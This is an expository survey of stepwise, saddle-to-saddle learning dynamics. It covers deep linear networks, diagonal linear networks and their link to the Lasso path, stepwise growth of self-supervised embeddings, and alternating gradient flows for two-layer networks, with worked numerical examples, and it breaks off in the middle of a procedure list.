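*The loss landscape of deep linear neural networks* (Achour, Malgouyres and Gerchinovitz, 2021) gives an exact criterion, based on the ranks of partial products, for whether a saddle of a deep linear network is strict. Every saddle is strict if the network has only one hidden layer. In deeper networks, every non-strict saddle computes the best possible map of its rank, so it fits the strongest modes. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) likewise classifies as strict any critical point that fits a weaker mode while skipping a stronger one. For singular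 values 3, 2 and 1, the non-strict saddles have losses 7, 2.5 and 0.5, which are the plateau heights of the staircase.

Achour and colleagues also trained five-layer linear networks on random data, starting some near a strict saddle and others near a non-strict one, at a distance of about 10% of the saddle's norm. The optimizer, Adam, left the strict saddles quickly but usually needed many epochs (passes through the data) to leave the non-strict ones. This shows that non-strict saddles can slow training, though the researchers placed the networks near them by hand. Plateaus don't require non-strict saddles, since they also occur in two-layer linear networks, where every saddle is strict.

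### Narrow networks inside wide ones

Low-rank saddles are an example of a more general structure. A two-layer network computes a sum over hidden units,

f(x) = Σᵢ φ(x; uᵢ)vᵢ

where uᵢ holds the input weights of unit i, vᵢ its output weights, and φ is the unit's response. Zhang and colleagues proved two theorems about networks with a layer of this form, where a unit can also be a convolutional kernel or an attention head.

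By the first theorem, any critical point of a network with H − 1 units gives critical points of a network with H units that compute the same function. One way to construct them is to copy a unit and split its output weights between the original and the copy in proportions 1 − γ and γ. The function doesn't change, so neither do the errors. The gradient for the copy's output weights is the same as for the original unit in the narrow network, and the gradient for its input weights is γ times the old one. Both gradients were zero in the narrow network, so they are zero in the wider one too.

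The second theorem concerns invariant manifolds, sets of weights that gradient flow never leaves. Two equal units, for instance, stay equal forever. To prove this, write θᵢ for all the weights of unit i and e for the network's errors on the training data. Every unit obeys the same equation, so

dθᵢ/dt = g(θᵢ, e) for every unit i

θ₁ = θ₂ implies d(θ₁ − θ₂)/dt = g(θ₁, e) − g(θ₂, e) = 0

Both theorems give more when φ has additional structure:

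| Property of the unit | Adding a unit without changing the function | Relation that gradient flow preserves |
|---|---|---|
| none needed | copy a unit and divide its output weights | two units are equal |
| zero input weights give zero response | add a unit with all weights zero | a unit is zero |
| scaling the input weights scales the response (ReLU, for positive factors) | add a rescaled copy and adjust the output weights | two units are proportional |
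| the response is linear in the input weights | add a combination of existing units and adjust the output weights | units are linearly dependent |

A ReLU unit outputs its weighted input when that is positive and zero otherwise. Zhang and colleagues credit Fukumizu and Amari with the first two ways of adding a unit, and added the other two themselves because copying a unit and dividing its output weights doesn't describe the saddles that networks visited in their simulations. Those saddles had linearly dependent units in linear networks and proportional units in ReLU networks.

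Each independent relation of this kind lets us remove a unit without changing the function. For instance, if two units are equal, we can delete one and double the other's output weights. The effective width is the number of units left after all such removals. In a linear network, it corresponds to the number of linearly independent units, so effective width and rank increase together along the staircase.

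### A path from width h to width h + 1

Together, the two theorems provide a route from each saddle to the next. Suppose a critical point has h active units and all other units at zero, and a small change to one dormant unit lowers the loss. If we make that change and leave the other dormant units at zero, they stay at zero during training, so the network trains like one with h + 1 units. If it converges, it reaches a critical point of that narrower network, which by the first theorem is also a critical point of the full network. If activating another unit would lower the loss further, this point is a saddle and the construction can be repeated.

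In the two-mode example, suppose the network starts at the origin and we give the first hidden unit tiny weights along the stronger mode. Training then moves the network to the saddle with loss 0.5. If we then make a tiny change to the second unit along the weaker mode, training moves the network from that saddle to the full fit.

But the first unit could also start along the weaker mode. The network would then move to the saddle with loss 4.5, which also has effective width one. Both routes exist in the landscape, and they differ only in how exact the starting weights have to be. While the weaker mode grows from 0.001 to 1, the stronger one grows by a factor of about a billion, so it would have to start below 10⁻¹² to stay below 0.001 throughout. A random start practically never meets this condition. Explaining why requires comparing growth rates, which the two theorems don't involve.

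With D modes there are 2ᴰ subsets, each a possible stopping point, but a network that learns one mode at a time visits only D + 1 of them, counting the origin and the full fit. For ten modes, that is 11 out of 1,024. Zhang and colleagues describe which saddle of each width a linear network approaches in general as an open problem.

Some networks skip the intermediate saddles altogether, as happens when all singular values are equal. With two equal modes, the landscape still has all its invariant manifolds, and it has even more critical points of rank one, because any mixture of the two modes gives one. Whether training meets a saddle also depends on the starting weights, which don't change the landscape. Achour and colleagues reinterpret an earlier proof to show that gradient descent on wide enough deep linear networks meets no non-strict saddle when it starts from Xavier initialization,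 a standard choice of random weights.

A randomly initialized network is never exactly on one of the narrow manifolds, because its units are neither zero nor equal. It also cannot reach one in finite time, since a training path that is on a manifold at any moment must have been on it from the start. The network can only come close, and small deviations can grow. Whether training follows the route therefore depends on whether one unit or direction outgrows the others during each plateau. Zhang and colleagues leave open how close the weights must be to a manifold for the network to get near the next saddle before it drifts off the manifold.

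## Diagonal linear networks switch on one coefficient at a time

The proof of the whole staircase for fully connected linear networks from a random start requires uncorrelated inputs. Diagonal linear networks are simple enough that researchers can calculate the whole training path for correlated inputs too. When inputs are correlated, a diagonal network can start using a feature and later drop it.

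### Two weights for each coefficient

A diagonal linear network is a linear regression in which each coefficient is a product of two weights. It predicts y as β₁x₁ + … + β_d x_d, where βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ, so each input feature has its own hidden unit. The loss L is half the mean squared error. L has no saddles as a function of β, so gradient descent on β would converge to the minimum. The saddles appear because training adjusts u and v instead of β.

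Let gᵢ be the derivative of L with respect to βᵢ. Gradient flow on the weights is then

duᵢ/dt = −vᵢgᵢ

dvᵢ/dt = −uᵢgᵢ

At a critical point, every feature has either gᵢ = 0 or both weights equal to zero. The coefficients are therefore the best fit using some subset of the features, with the rest set to zero. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Pesme and Flammarion, 2023) proves that each of these points is a saddle unless it minimizes the loss. As with the modes in the previous section, each subset has one candidate stopping point. But when features are correlated, adding a feature to the subset changes the best coefficients for the others.

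Suppose all uᵢ start at √2·α and all vᵢ at zero, so that β starts at zero. Gradient flow conserves uᵢ² − vᵢ², which stays at 2α², and the coefficients obey

dβᵢ/dt = −(uᵢ² + vᵢ²)gᵢ = −2√(βᵢ² + α⁴)·gᵢ

In ordinary regression, dβᵢ/dt = −gᵢ. The extra factor is roughly 2|βᵢ| for a coefficient much larger than α², so the gradient changes large coefficients quickly and those near zero hardly at all.

### Why small starting weights favour few coefficients

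Dividing the last equation by its extra factor gives

d/dt [½ arcsinh(βᵢ/α²)] = −gᵢ

where arcsinh is the inverse of the hyperbolic sine. The gradient thus moves a transformed version of each coefficient at the plain rate −gᵢ. This is the continuous form of mirror descent, a method that applies gradient steps to the slope of a chosen function, the potential, instead of to the coefficients themselves. Here the potential is

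φ(β) = ½ Σᵢ [βᵢ arcsinh(βᵢ/α²) − √(βᵢ² + α⁴) + α²]

For small α it is close to log(1/α) times the ℓ₁ norm of β (the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients). For large α it is close to a multiple of the sum of the squared coefficients.

The potential matters most when many choices of β fit the data perfectly. *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2020) proved that if gradient flow reaches a perfect fit, it is the one with the lowest potential. Suppose a perfect fit requires only that 2β₁ + β₂ = 2. The solution with the smallest sum of squares is (0.8, 0.4), and the one with the smallest ℓ₁ norm is (1, 0). Minimizing the potential gives (0.81, 0.38) for α = 1, (0.97, 0.07) for α = 0.1 and (0.996, 0.007) for α = 0.01.

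A small ℓ₁ norm usually means a sparse solution, one with few nonzero coefficients. If only r of d coefficients matter and the features are random, the solution with the smallest ℓ₁ norm predicts well from on the order of r log d samples, whereas the one with the smallest sum of squares needs on the order of d. Woodworth and colleagues guarantee a nearly minimal ℓ₁ norm only for exponentially small α, and they suggest that some experiments may therefore be unable to reach the sparse limit.

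The same transformation explains the plateaus. Let sᵢ be the transformed coefficient divided by log(1/α), and measure time in units of log(1/α). On this rescaled clock, dsᵢ/dt = −gᵢ, so sᵢ is simply the integral of the negative gradient. Converting back, the size of the coefficient is about ½α^(2 − 2|sᵢ|), unless sᵢ is very close to zero. For α = 10⁻⁶ this gives:

| sᵢ | Coefficient βᵢ |
|---|---|
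| 0.5 | 0.0000005 |
| 0.8 | 0.002 |
| 0.9 | 0.03 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 1.1 | 8 |

As α shrinks, this relation makes a coefficient negligible while sᵢ lies between −1 and 1. The coefficient can take any positive value once sᵢ reaches 1, and any negative value once sᵢ reaches −1.

### The algorithm

Pesme and Flammarion turn this switch into a procedure that lists every saddle the network visits and the rescaled time at which it leaves:

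1. Start with all coefficients βᵢ and all integrals sᵢ at zero.
2. Hold β fixed and let each sᵢ change at the constant rate −gᵢ until one that was strictly between −1 and 1 reaches either end.
3. Refit β by minimizing the loss under sign constraints. Coefficients with sᵢ = 1 must be zero or positive, those with sᵢ = −1 must be zero or negative, and all others must be zero.
4. If the gradient is now zero, stop. Otherwise go back to step 2.

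The second step is the plateau and the third is the drop. In ordinary time, the duration of a refit does not grow as α shrinks, while the wait before it grows like log(1/α), so the refit is instantaneous on the rescaled clock. After the refit, the gradient for each active coefficient is zero, so its sᵢ stays at 1 or −1 while the integrals for the other coefficients keep changing.

The sign constraints arise because a coefficient can't change sign during a refit. Its integral would first have to move from 1 to −1, which takes time on the rescaled clock. Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, explain this through the conserved quantity uᵢ² − vᵢ², which forces the two weights back to their tiny starting values before their product can change sign. They also prove that their two-step model of training reproduces the path in the limit of small α.

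A refit doesn't reset the integrals of the inactive coefficients. Suppose two of them are at 0.9 and 0.3 and now grow at rates 0.1 and 0.5. The first will reach 1 after one unit of time and the second after 1.4, so the feature with the smaller gradient activates first. A greedy method that always adds the feature with the largest current gradient would add the second. Pesme and Flammarion use this difference to reject the common belief that saddle-to-saddle training always follows the direction in which the loss curves downwards most steeply. In diagonal networks, that rule would give orthogonal matching pursuit, a greedy regression method that need not end at the solution with the smallest ℓ₁ norm.

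The order in which coefficients activate depends on the units of the features as well as on their usefulness. Doubling the scale of a feature doubles its initial gradient and halves the time before its coefficient activates, but does not change the best fit the feature can provide.

### What the theorem covers

Pesme and Flammarion proved that as α goes to zero, the coefficients at ordinary time t·log(1/α) converge to the piecewise constant path that the algorithm produces. The convergence is uniform on any bounded closed interval of t that contains no jump. The data only have to be in general position, a technical condition that holds with probability one when the features are drawn from a continuous distribution. The theorem applies whether there are more features than samples or fewer.

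The loss strictly decreases at every step. With n samples, each saddle on the path has at most n nonzero coefficients, and the path ends after finitely many steps at a minimizer of the loss with the smallest ℓ₁ norm.

If the features are uncorrelated and have unit variance, each coefficient evolves independently. It switches on at rescaled time 1/|βᵢ*|, where βᵢ* is its final value, and jumps straight to that value. The modes of a fully connected two-layer network follow the same timing. Nearly uncorrelated features give nearly the same path if only a few true coefficients are nonzero and their sizes are far enough apart.

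An earlier theorem, in Berthier's *Incremental Learning in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2022), already allowed some correlations. Berthier studied coefficients of the form uᵢ²/4, which can't be negative. He assumed that every feature is positively correlated with the target and that no two features are positively correlated with each other. Under these conditions coefficients only grow, so once a coefficient is active, it stays active. The coefficient that lowers the loss the most can still activate last, as it did in one of Berthier's simulations with four features.

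For deeper networks, *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* gives a similar algorithm in which the waiting time is a distance divided by a speed. The speed is the size of the gradient, as before, and the distance depends on the relative sizes of the coefficient's starting weights. The final solution minimizes an ℓ₁ norm weighted by these distances. In the paper's example with four features, minimizing the ordinary ℓ₁ norm selects the third and fourth, but halving the penalty on the first coefficient selects the first and fourth. The starting weights, as well as the data, can therefore affect which features count as the simplest explanation.

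All these results describe gradient flow in the limit of vanishing initial weights, and the weights may have to be extremely small before training closely follows that limit. Pesme and Flammarion give no rate of convergence, and their simulations matched the limit less closely after each saddle. Some of their illustrations use an initialization scale of α = 10⁻¹²⁰.

Large training steps also affect which solution the network learns, because gradient descent with step size γ multiplies uᵢ² − vᵢ² by 1 − (γgᵢ)² at every step instead of conserving it. In *Mind the Drift*, Sanyal, Jacobs and Burkholz (2026) separate the consequences into two effects. One changes the effective starting scale of each coefficient and can favour denser solutions. The other builds up when successive gradients have the same sign, and can either reinforce the first or restore the preference for a sparse solution.

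### A coefficient that switches on and off

With positively correlated features, a coefficient can switch off again. Let x₁, x₂ and z be independent with mean zero and unit variance, and let

y = 1.1x₁ + x₂

x₃ = 0.9(x₁ + x₂)/√2 + √0.19·z

The third feature, x₃, also has unit variance. It is a noisy blend of x₁ and x₂, the two features that determine y. Its correlation with y is about 0.90, compared with 0.74 for x₁ and 0.67 for x₂. But once the network uses both x₁ and x₂, x₃ adds nothing, because its remaining part, z, is unrelated to y.

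At β = 0, the integrals for the three coefficients grow at rates 1.1, 1 and 1.336. The third reaches 1 first, at time 1/1.336 ≈ 0.75, when the other two are at 0.82 and 0.75. The network then fits y with x₃ alone, which gives β₃ = 1.34.

This fit already explains most of what x₁ and x₂ could explain, so their integrals slow down to rates of 0.25 and 0.15. The integral for x₁ takes another 0.71 units of time to reach 1, while the one for x₂ would take 1.68. β₁ therefore switches on at time 1.46, and the refit reduces β₃ to 1.07.

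The integral for x₂ now stands at 0.85 and grows at rate 0.32. It reaches 1 at time 1.91. All three coefficients may now be positive, and the best fit is the true rule, in which β₃ is zero:

| Rescaled time | β₁ | β₂ | β₃ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.105 |
| 0.75 to 1.46 | 0 | 0 | 1.34 | 0.212 |
| 1.46 to 1.91 | 0.42 | 0 | 1.07 | 0.160 |
| after 1.91 | 1.1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

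The active sets are, in order, {3}, {1, 3} and {1, 2}. The path is not nested, since the final set does not contain coefficient 3, which the network switched on first. The last step replaces coefficient 3 with coefficient 2, so the number of active coefficients stays at two even though the loss falls to zero.

At a finite starting scale, β₃ switches off much less abruptly than the table suggests. When x₁ and x₂ have nearly replaced x₃, the pull on β₃ and the extra factor in the equation of motion are both proportional to β₃. This gives dβ₃/dt ≈ −0.38β₃², so β₃ decays only like 1/(0.38t) in ordinary time. With α = 10⁻⁶, the last jump comes at an ordinary time of about 26, and β₃ takes roughly 30 more units to fall to 0.1. This delay does not grow with log(1/α), so it vanishes in rescaled time in the limit of small α.

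Pesme and Flammarion give an example with only two features in which a coefficient switches off and later returns with the opposite sign. The coefficients go from (0, 0) to (0.2, 0), then to (0, 1.6), and then to (−0.2, 2). At the second jump, the best unconstrained fit has a negative first coefficient, but the sign constraint rules this out, so that coefficient drops to zero. It stays at zero while its integral moves from 1 to −1, and then it becomes negative. In other simulations, several coefficients switched off at the same time.

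A typical step adds one active coefficient, and under Berthier's conditions every step adds exactly one. In general, the loss falls at every step, but the number of active coefficients can rise, stay the same or fall. An intermediate solution can be a useful approximation without being part of the final one, as x₃ is here. Transformers can also form structures during training that later disappear, though not necessarily by this mechanism.

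### The Lasso as a running average

The Lasso, a standard statistical method, also uses the ℓ₁ norm. It minimizes L(β) + λ‖β‖₁, where λ sets the strength of the ℓ₁ penalty. As λ decreases from a large value, features enter the solution one after another, much as they do during training. If we set λ = 1/t, a single feature with unit variance and best coefficient b > 0 enters both the Lasso solution and the path with jumps at t = 1/b. *Sparse Recovery via Differential Inclusions* (Osher, Ruan and colleagues, 2014) uses this case to compare the two. The Lasso coefficient is b − 1/t, which is always too small because of the penalty, whereas the path with jumps goes straight to b. The paper studies a signal processing method that follows the same algorithm as the network, and it appeared years before anyone connected that method to neural networks.

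The two paths are related through an average over time. Because the loss is quadratic, its gradient is linear in β, so the integral of the gradient up to time t equals t times the gradient at the average of β over that time. This average satisfies almost the same equation as the Lasso solution. The equations match exactly only if, at time t, sᵢ is still 1 for every coefficient with a positive average and still −1 for every coefficient with a negative average.

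The three-feature example meets this condition, because s₃ stays at 1 after β₃ has returned to zero. At t = 3, the network's coefficients are (1.1, 1, 0), and their average since the start is (0.46, 0.36, 0.48), which is exactly the Lasso solution for λ = 1/3. The Lasso keeps x₃ for every λ between zero and about 1.34, with a coefficient of about 1.44λ when all three coefficients are nonzero. It drops x₃ only as λ goes to zero, whereas the network drops it at t = 1.91. The two-feature example fails the condition, because the average of its first coefficient is still positive while the integral for that coefficient moves towards −1.

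*Diagonal Linear Networks and the Lasso Regularization Path* (Berthier, 2025) proves the general result that, in the limit of small starting weights, the averaged path solves the Lasso problem with λ = 1/t if every coefficient of the Lasso solution, multiplied by t, changes in only one direction as t grows. This condition held in 76% of 1,000 random problems with four features and three samples. When it fails, the averaged path solves the problem only approximately, and Berthier bounds the error by a measure of how far the Lasso path departs from the condition. In the examples he plotted, the Lasso objective at the averaged path was at most 4% above the minimum.

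## Self-supervised networks gain one embedding dimension at a time

Supervised linear networks need at least two layers to learn in steps, because the plateaus come from multiplying small weights together. In self-supervised learning, one layer is enough, because the loss compares the network's outputs with one another instead of with given answers. The loss therefore contains products of weights even if the network does not.

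### Learning from pairs of views

Self-supervised learning trains a network on data without labels. In its joint-embedding form, the data are pairs of views of the same thing, such as two random crops of one photograph. The network turns each view into d numbers, its embedding, and training pulls the two embeddings of a pair together. This goal alone has a useless solution, known as collapse, in which every input gets the same embedding. *Joint Embedding vs Reconstruction* (2025) therefore adds the constraint that the d embedding coordinates must be uncorrelated and equally large across the data. The popular methods Barlow Twins, SimCLR and VICReg build a similar requirement into the loss.

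Simon, Knutins and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stepwise Nature of Self-Supervised Learning*, simplified the Barlow Twins loss enough to solve the training equations. Their network is a single matrix W, which gives an input x the embedding Wx. For n pairs (xᵢ, xᵢ′), they define

Γ = (1/2n) Σᵢ (xᵢxᵢ′ᵀ + xᵢ′xᵢᵀ)

L = ‖WΓWᵀ − I‖²

The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries. The matrix WΓWᵀ contains the correlations between the embedding coordinates of one view and those of the other. Its diagonal entries should be one so that the views agree, and its other entries should be zero so that no coordinate repeats another.

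Each eigenvector of Γ is a direction in the input. Its eigenvalue γ is the average product of the two views' components along that direction, so it is large if the component is large and similar in both views. For example, overall brightness would have a large γ because two crops of a photograph usually share it, while random noise in single pixels would have a γ near zero.

### The growth of each direction

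Gradient flow on this loss is dW/dt = −4(WΓWᵀ − I)WΓ. As in the supervised case, it becomes solvable from an aligned start, in which W responds only to the top d eigenvectors of Γ and sends them to perpendicular directions of the embedding. If s is the singular value of W for a direction with eigenvalue γ, then

ds/dt = 4γs(1 − γs²)

L = Σ (1 − γs²)²

where the sum runs over the d directions. The quantity c = γs² is an eigenvalue of the correlation matrix WΓWᵀ. It obeys dc/dt = 8γc(1 − c), so it follows a logistic curve from almost zero up to one, like a mode of a two-layer supervised network. From a small start, it reaches one half at about

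τ = −log(s(0)²γ)/(8γ)

The starting size enters only through the logarithm, so γ mostly determines the order. For three directions that all start at s(0) = 0.0001, the formulas give:

| γ | Time τ | Final s | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.11 | 0.71 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.30 | 1.00 | 1 | 0 |

Here the loss drops by one each time, whereas in the supervised staircase with singular values 3, 2 and 1 it dropped by 4.5, 2 and 0.5. The network never learns a direction with negative γ, along which the two views tend to disagree, because any weight on it would raise the loss.

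As in supervised linear networks, small random initial weights soon align with the fastest-growing directions. Simon and colleagues derived this for their model but did not fully prove it. Each new direction grows in the part of the embedding space that earlier directions don't occupy. Once all d dimensions are in use, the remaining input directions stay negligible.

Many other choices of W also reach zero loss. If the example above had only two embedding dimensions, training would fill them with the directions γ = 3 and γ = 2, but the directions γ = 2 and γ = 1 would also give zero loss. The squared weights sum to 0.83 for the first pair and 1.5 for the second. Simon and colleagues proved that the top d directions always give the zero-loss solution with the smallest sum of squared weights.

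A test of the formulas used 500 images from CIFAR-10, with two random 20 × 20 crops from each. A linear network with ten embedding dimensions started from random weights of scale 10⁻⁷. The loss began near ten and fell by one at each step, and the loss and eigenvalues closely followed the predictions.

### From linear models to wide networks

The same solution applies to models that are linear in a fixed transformation φ(x) of the input, even if φ(x) has infinitely many components. Such a model's behaviour depends only on its kernel, the inner products φ(x)·φ(x′). Simon and colleagues rewrote their solution in terms of the kernel, and the growth law stayed the same. The values γ are then the eigenvalues of a 2n × 2n matrix computed from the kernel on all the views. When the two views of each pair are identical, the model learns the top components of the kernel itself, as in kernel principal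 component analysis.

This version matters for neural networks because very wide ones can behave like kernel models. When they do, their neural tangent kernel, which describes how a small training step on one input changes the output on another, stays almost constant during training. In this limit, the self-supervised model still shows plateaus from a small start, whereas supervised networks do not.

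Simon and colleagues assumed that the kernel stays constant. Fleissner, Anil and Ghoshdastidar (2024), in *Infinite Width Limits of Self Supervised Neural Networks*, proved this assumption for two-layer networks with this loss, and noted that it fails for some contrastive losses, which also push unrelated inputs apart. But their theorem assumes a starting loss below one, which requires all d eigenvalues to be above zero already. Embeddings near zero give a loss of about d, so the theorem doesn't cover the near-zero starts that produce the clearest steps. Fleissner and colleagues think the condition is probably unnecessary, and in their experiments the kernel came close to constant without it.

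### Steps in deep networks

Practical networks are not kernel models, since their kernels change a lot during training. Simon and colleagues therefore trained ResNet-50, a deep image network, on STL-10 images with the Barlow Twins, SimCLR and VICReg losses. In one set of runs, they shrank the usual starting weights to 9–13% of their size and used small learning rates. With all three losses, the eigenvalues of the embeddings rose one after another, and the loss fell in steps. They had tuned the starting scale to make the steps clear without slowing training too much. A linear classifier trained on the resulting features was generally a few percent less accurate than one trained on features from standard runs.

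With standard starting weights and learning rates, the steps were less distinct. At any time, most eigenvalues lay in one of two bands, a lower one for those that had not yet grown and an upper one for those that had, with few in between. During training, eigenvalues moved from the lower band to the upper one. With Barlow Twins and VICReg, several seemed to move at once, while SimCLR still showed steps in the loss curve. The two bands are good evidence that a dimension grows quickly once it starts, but they do not establish that dimensions grow strictly one at a time. A fourth method, BYOL, did not immediately show steps.

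The theory predicts the pattern of growth better than it predicts which features the network learns. Predictions from the kernel at the start of training matched the ResNets' embeddings poorly. When the predictions used the kernel after training, the predicted embeddings covered 52% to 62% of the space spanned by the real ones, compared with 2.5% for random subspaces. Simon and colleagues also found steps in the networks' hidden layers at the same times as in the embeddings, although their theory does not cover hidden layers.

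In the standard runs, many eigenvalues were still small late in training. Simon and colleagues suggest that self-supervised training is slow because the weak directions take so long to emerge. They propose speeding it up by amplifying the gradient along directions in which the embeddings still vary little, but did not test this.

### Evidence from newer systems

Practitioners often use the hidden representation, usually called the backbone, from which a final part of the network, the projector, computes the embedding. The backbone and the embedding can evolve differently. *AdaDim* (2025) tracked four self-supervised methods on ResNet-50 over 2,000 passes through the CIFAR-100 images and counted the eigenvalues above a fixed threshold. The count kept rising until late in training in the backbone but levelled off earlier in the embedding. This is consistent with a gradual gain of dimensions,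 but the count gives little evidence about whether they arrive one at a time.

Other measurements show no gap between grown and ungrown dimensions in the backbone. *Why all roads don't lead to Rome* (2025) describes a smaller ResNet trained with Barlow Twins on 100 classes of ImageNet. At every checkpoint, the eigenvalues of the last layer before the projector closely followed a power law, which suggests a smooth decline from large to small. Demirel, Dominé and colleagues (2026) also point out in *λ-JEPA* that a high-dimensional embedding does not guarantee a high-dimensional backbone. If the backbone contains only one variable X, equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, the projector can output X and its absolute value. These are uncorrelated, so the embedding has two dimensions although the backbone has one. Demirel and colleagues observed the same mismatch in VICReg and two newer methods.

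Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) train a network to predict one view's embedding from another's. A slowly updated copy of the network usually provides the embedding to predict. *Drive vs. Decay* (De Melo Costa, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) analyses a linear JEPA near zero weights. Each direction can escape from zero only if its driving rate exceeds its decay rate. If none can, zero is a stable resting point instead of a saddle, and the network collapses. BYOL also uses a slowly updated copy, so a similar competition may affect whether it learns in steps.

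De Melo Costa and colleagues compared the number of escaping directions, estimated from the starting weights, with the effective rank of the trained embeddings in 810 runs on three tabular data sets. Effective rank is a smooth measure of how many dimensions the embeddings use. The correlation was about 0.91 on two data sets and 0.62 on the third. This supports the idea that escape from zero limits how many dimensions a network gains, but effective rank cannot show whether the network gains them one at a time. The ImageNet training curves in *PEIRA* (2026) have the same limitation because they also track effective rank.

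Word2vec, which learns a vector for each word from the words that occur near it, provides the clearest newer example of individual steps. In *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) approximated word2vec's loss for word vectors near zero and weighted the word pairs so that the approximation became a multiple of ‖WWᵀ − M‖², where M measures how much more often words occur together than chance would predict. The model then learns the eigenvectors of M in decreasing order of their eigenvalues μ, each after a time of about log(μ/s(0)²)/μ.

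Karkada and colleagues trained both the approximate model and ordinary word2vec on two billion tokens (words or pieces of text) from Wikipedia. The singular values grew much as predicted from both small and standard starting weights, though the directions mixed slightly in ordinary word2vec. The first three directions corresponded roughly to biography, government and geography. As in supervised linear networks, the directions that grow fastest are also the ones that improve the fit most, since learning a direction lowers the loss by an amount proportional to μ².

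### Equal drops, unequal speeds

Each direction that the simplified Barlow Twins model learns lowers the loss by one, so differences in fit cannot explain the order in which it learns them. Simon and colleagues show this by replacing s with √γ·s, which gives all directions the same loss curve. γ then affects only how fast gradient flow moves along that curve.

This also rules out the Bayesian trade-off between fit and complexity as an explanation of the order. This is an inference from the formulas, since Simon and colleagues did not study a posterior. It uses e^(−nL) in place of the likelihood, as if the loss L were a negative log-likelihood. Strictly, L is not an average of log probabilities for separate observations, because it averages the correlations over all pairs before squaring.

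Suppose Γ is positive definite, which means that every γ is positive. Substituting V = WΓ^(1/2) gives

L = ‖VVᵀ − I‖²

The loss written in terms of V no longer contains the eigenvalues γ. Rotating the input directions of V leaves this loss unchanged, and a rotation can swap the strongest direction with the weakest. Changing from W to V multiplies all volumes by the same constant. Every set of near-optimal weights that relies on one direction therefore has a counterpart of equal volume that relies on another. Both have the same loss, learning coefficient λ and multiplicity m, so none of these quantities can be used to rank the two sets.

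The 500-image experiment does not quite meet the assumption. Its inputs have 1,200 components, but 500 pairs can span at most 1,000 dimensions, so some γ must be zero. The argument still applies to the directions with positive γ, because rotating V among them leaves the loss unchanged.

The smallest example has one embedding dimension and two input directions, with γ = 3 and γ = 1:

L = (3w₁² + w₂² − 1)²

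The loss is zero on an ellipse, which becomes a circle in the V coordinates, and λ is 1/2 everywhere on it. Gradient flow that starts with both weights at 0.001 ends near (0.577, 0.008), almost entirely along the stronger direction. With a uniform prior over a large enough disc in the V coordinates, the posterior is spread evenly around the circle for every n, so more data would never make it concentrate on the stronger direction.

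A Gaussian prior on W centred at zero can break the tie because it favours small weights. A solution that uses only the stronger direction needs a squared weight of 1/3, compared with 1 for the weaker direction. If the prior variance is 1, the prior density is 1.4 times as high at the strong solution as at the weak one. If the variance is 0.01, the ratio is about 3 × 10¹⁴. This prior favours the direction that gradient flow learns first, but a Gaussian prior on V with equal variance in every direction would favour neither.

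The order in which directions grow under gradient flow also depends on the coordinates. If training adjusted V directly, every direction would grow from zero at the same rate, 4, so the order would disappear, even though the network could compute the same functions with the same losses.

The tie extends to the intermediate plateaus if we treat the networks that use k embedding dimensions as a separate model. Any k directions with positive γ give the same loss, d − k, and the same λ. The trade-off between fit and complexity can then affect how many dimensions the posterior uses, but only the prior can determine which ones.

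## Alternating gradient flows: a step-by-step model of two-layer networks

Each kind of network so far had its own equations and learned one mode, coefficient or embedding dimension at a time. Kunin and colleagues propose a single procedure, alternating gradient flows, to describe two-layer networks trained from small weights, including nonlinear networks. In this procedure, the network usually activates one hidden unit at a time. During each plateau in the loss, the weights of the dormant units rotate to align with the remaining error. At each drop, one dormant unit grows and the active units adjust to reduce the error.

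### Utility

A hidden unit computes a·σ(w·x), where w holds its input weights, a its output weights, and σ is an activation function with σ(0) = 0. Let r(x) be the residual, which is the desired output minus the output of the active units. Adding a dormant unit with weights θ = (w, a) and output f(x; θ) gives the loss

½E‖r‖² − E[f(x; θ)·r(x)] + ½E‖f(x; θ)‖²

where E averages over the data. The last term contains the unit's output twice, so it is negligible while θ is tiny. Only the middle term matters, and without its minus sign it is the unit's utility:

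U(θ) = E[f(x; θ)·r(x)]

A unit's utility measures how strongly its output correlates with the residual. Gradient flow moves a dormant unit in the direction that increases its utility. Dormant units hardly change the residual, so each one moves independently of the others.

Near zero, multiplying all of a unit's weights by c multiplies its utility by c^κ. The exponent κ is 2 for a linear or ReLU unit, whose output contains one factor of w and one of a. It is 3 for a unit that squares its input, because w then enters twice. If ρ is the length of θ and n its direction, gradient flow becomes

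dρ/dt = κρ^(κ − 1)·U(n)

dn/dt = ρ^(κ − 2)·(the part of ∇U(n) perpendicular to n)

The direction equation has one fewer power of ρ than the length equation because a sideways step turns a short vector more than a long one. If the weights have length 0.001, a sideways step of 0.001 turns them by 45 degrees, while an outward step of the same size only increases their length to 0.002.

The two-weight network with target s = 1 has utility uv. On the unit circle, this is largest when u = v. If the weights start at u = 0.001 and v = 0, by time 1.5 they have turned 42 of the 45 degrees towards that direction, but their length has only grown to 0.003. They reach length one at about time 7.3.

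For κ = 2, as in two-layer linear networks, alignment takes up almost none of the plateau if the initial weights are small enough. For κ above 2, shrinking the initial weights lengthens alignment and the plateau by the same factor, so alignment takes up a fixed share of the plateau.

### Which unit activates first

To predict when a unit activates, Kunin and colleagues add up its utility over time. The accumulated utility S is the integral of κU(n), and solving the equation for ρ gives the value of S at which the unit reaches length one:

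S = log(1/ρ(0)) for κ = 2

S = (ρ(0)^(2 − κ) − 1)/(κ − 2) for κ > 2

The first dormant unit to reach its threshold activates. The thresholds depend strongly on κ:

| Starting length | κ = 2 | κ = 3 | κ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 9 | 49.5 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 99 | 5,000 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 999 | 500,000 |

Suppose two units have the same constant utility but start at lengths 0.002 and 0.001. With κ = 2, the second has length 0.5 when the first reaches one, so they activate almost together. With κ = 3, the second has only doubled to 0.002 by then. Units with κ = 3 can therefore activate one at a time even if the data give them all the same utility.

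The full procedure repeats a cycle:

1. Start with every unit dormant.
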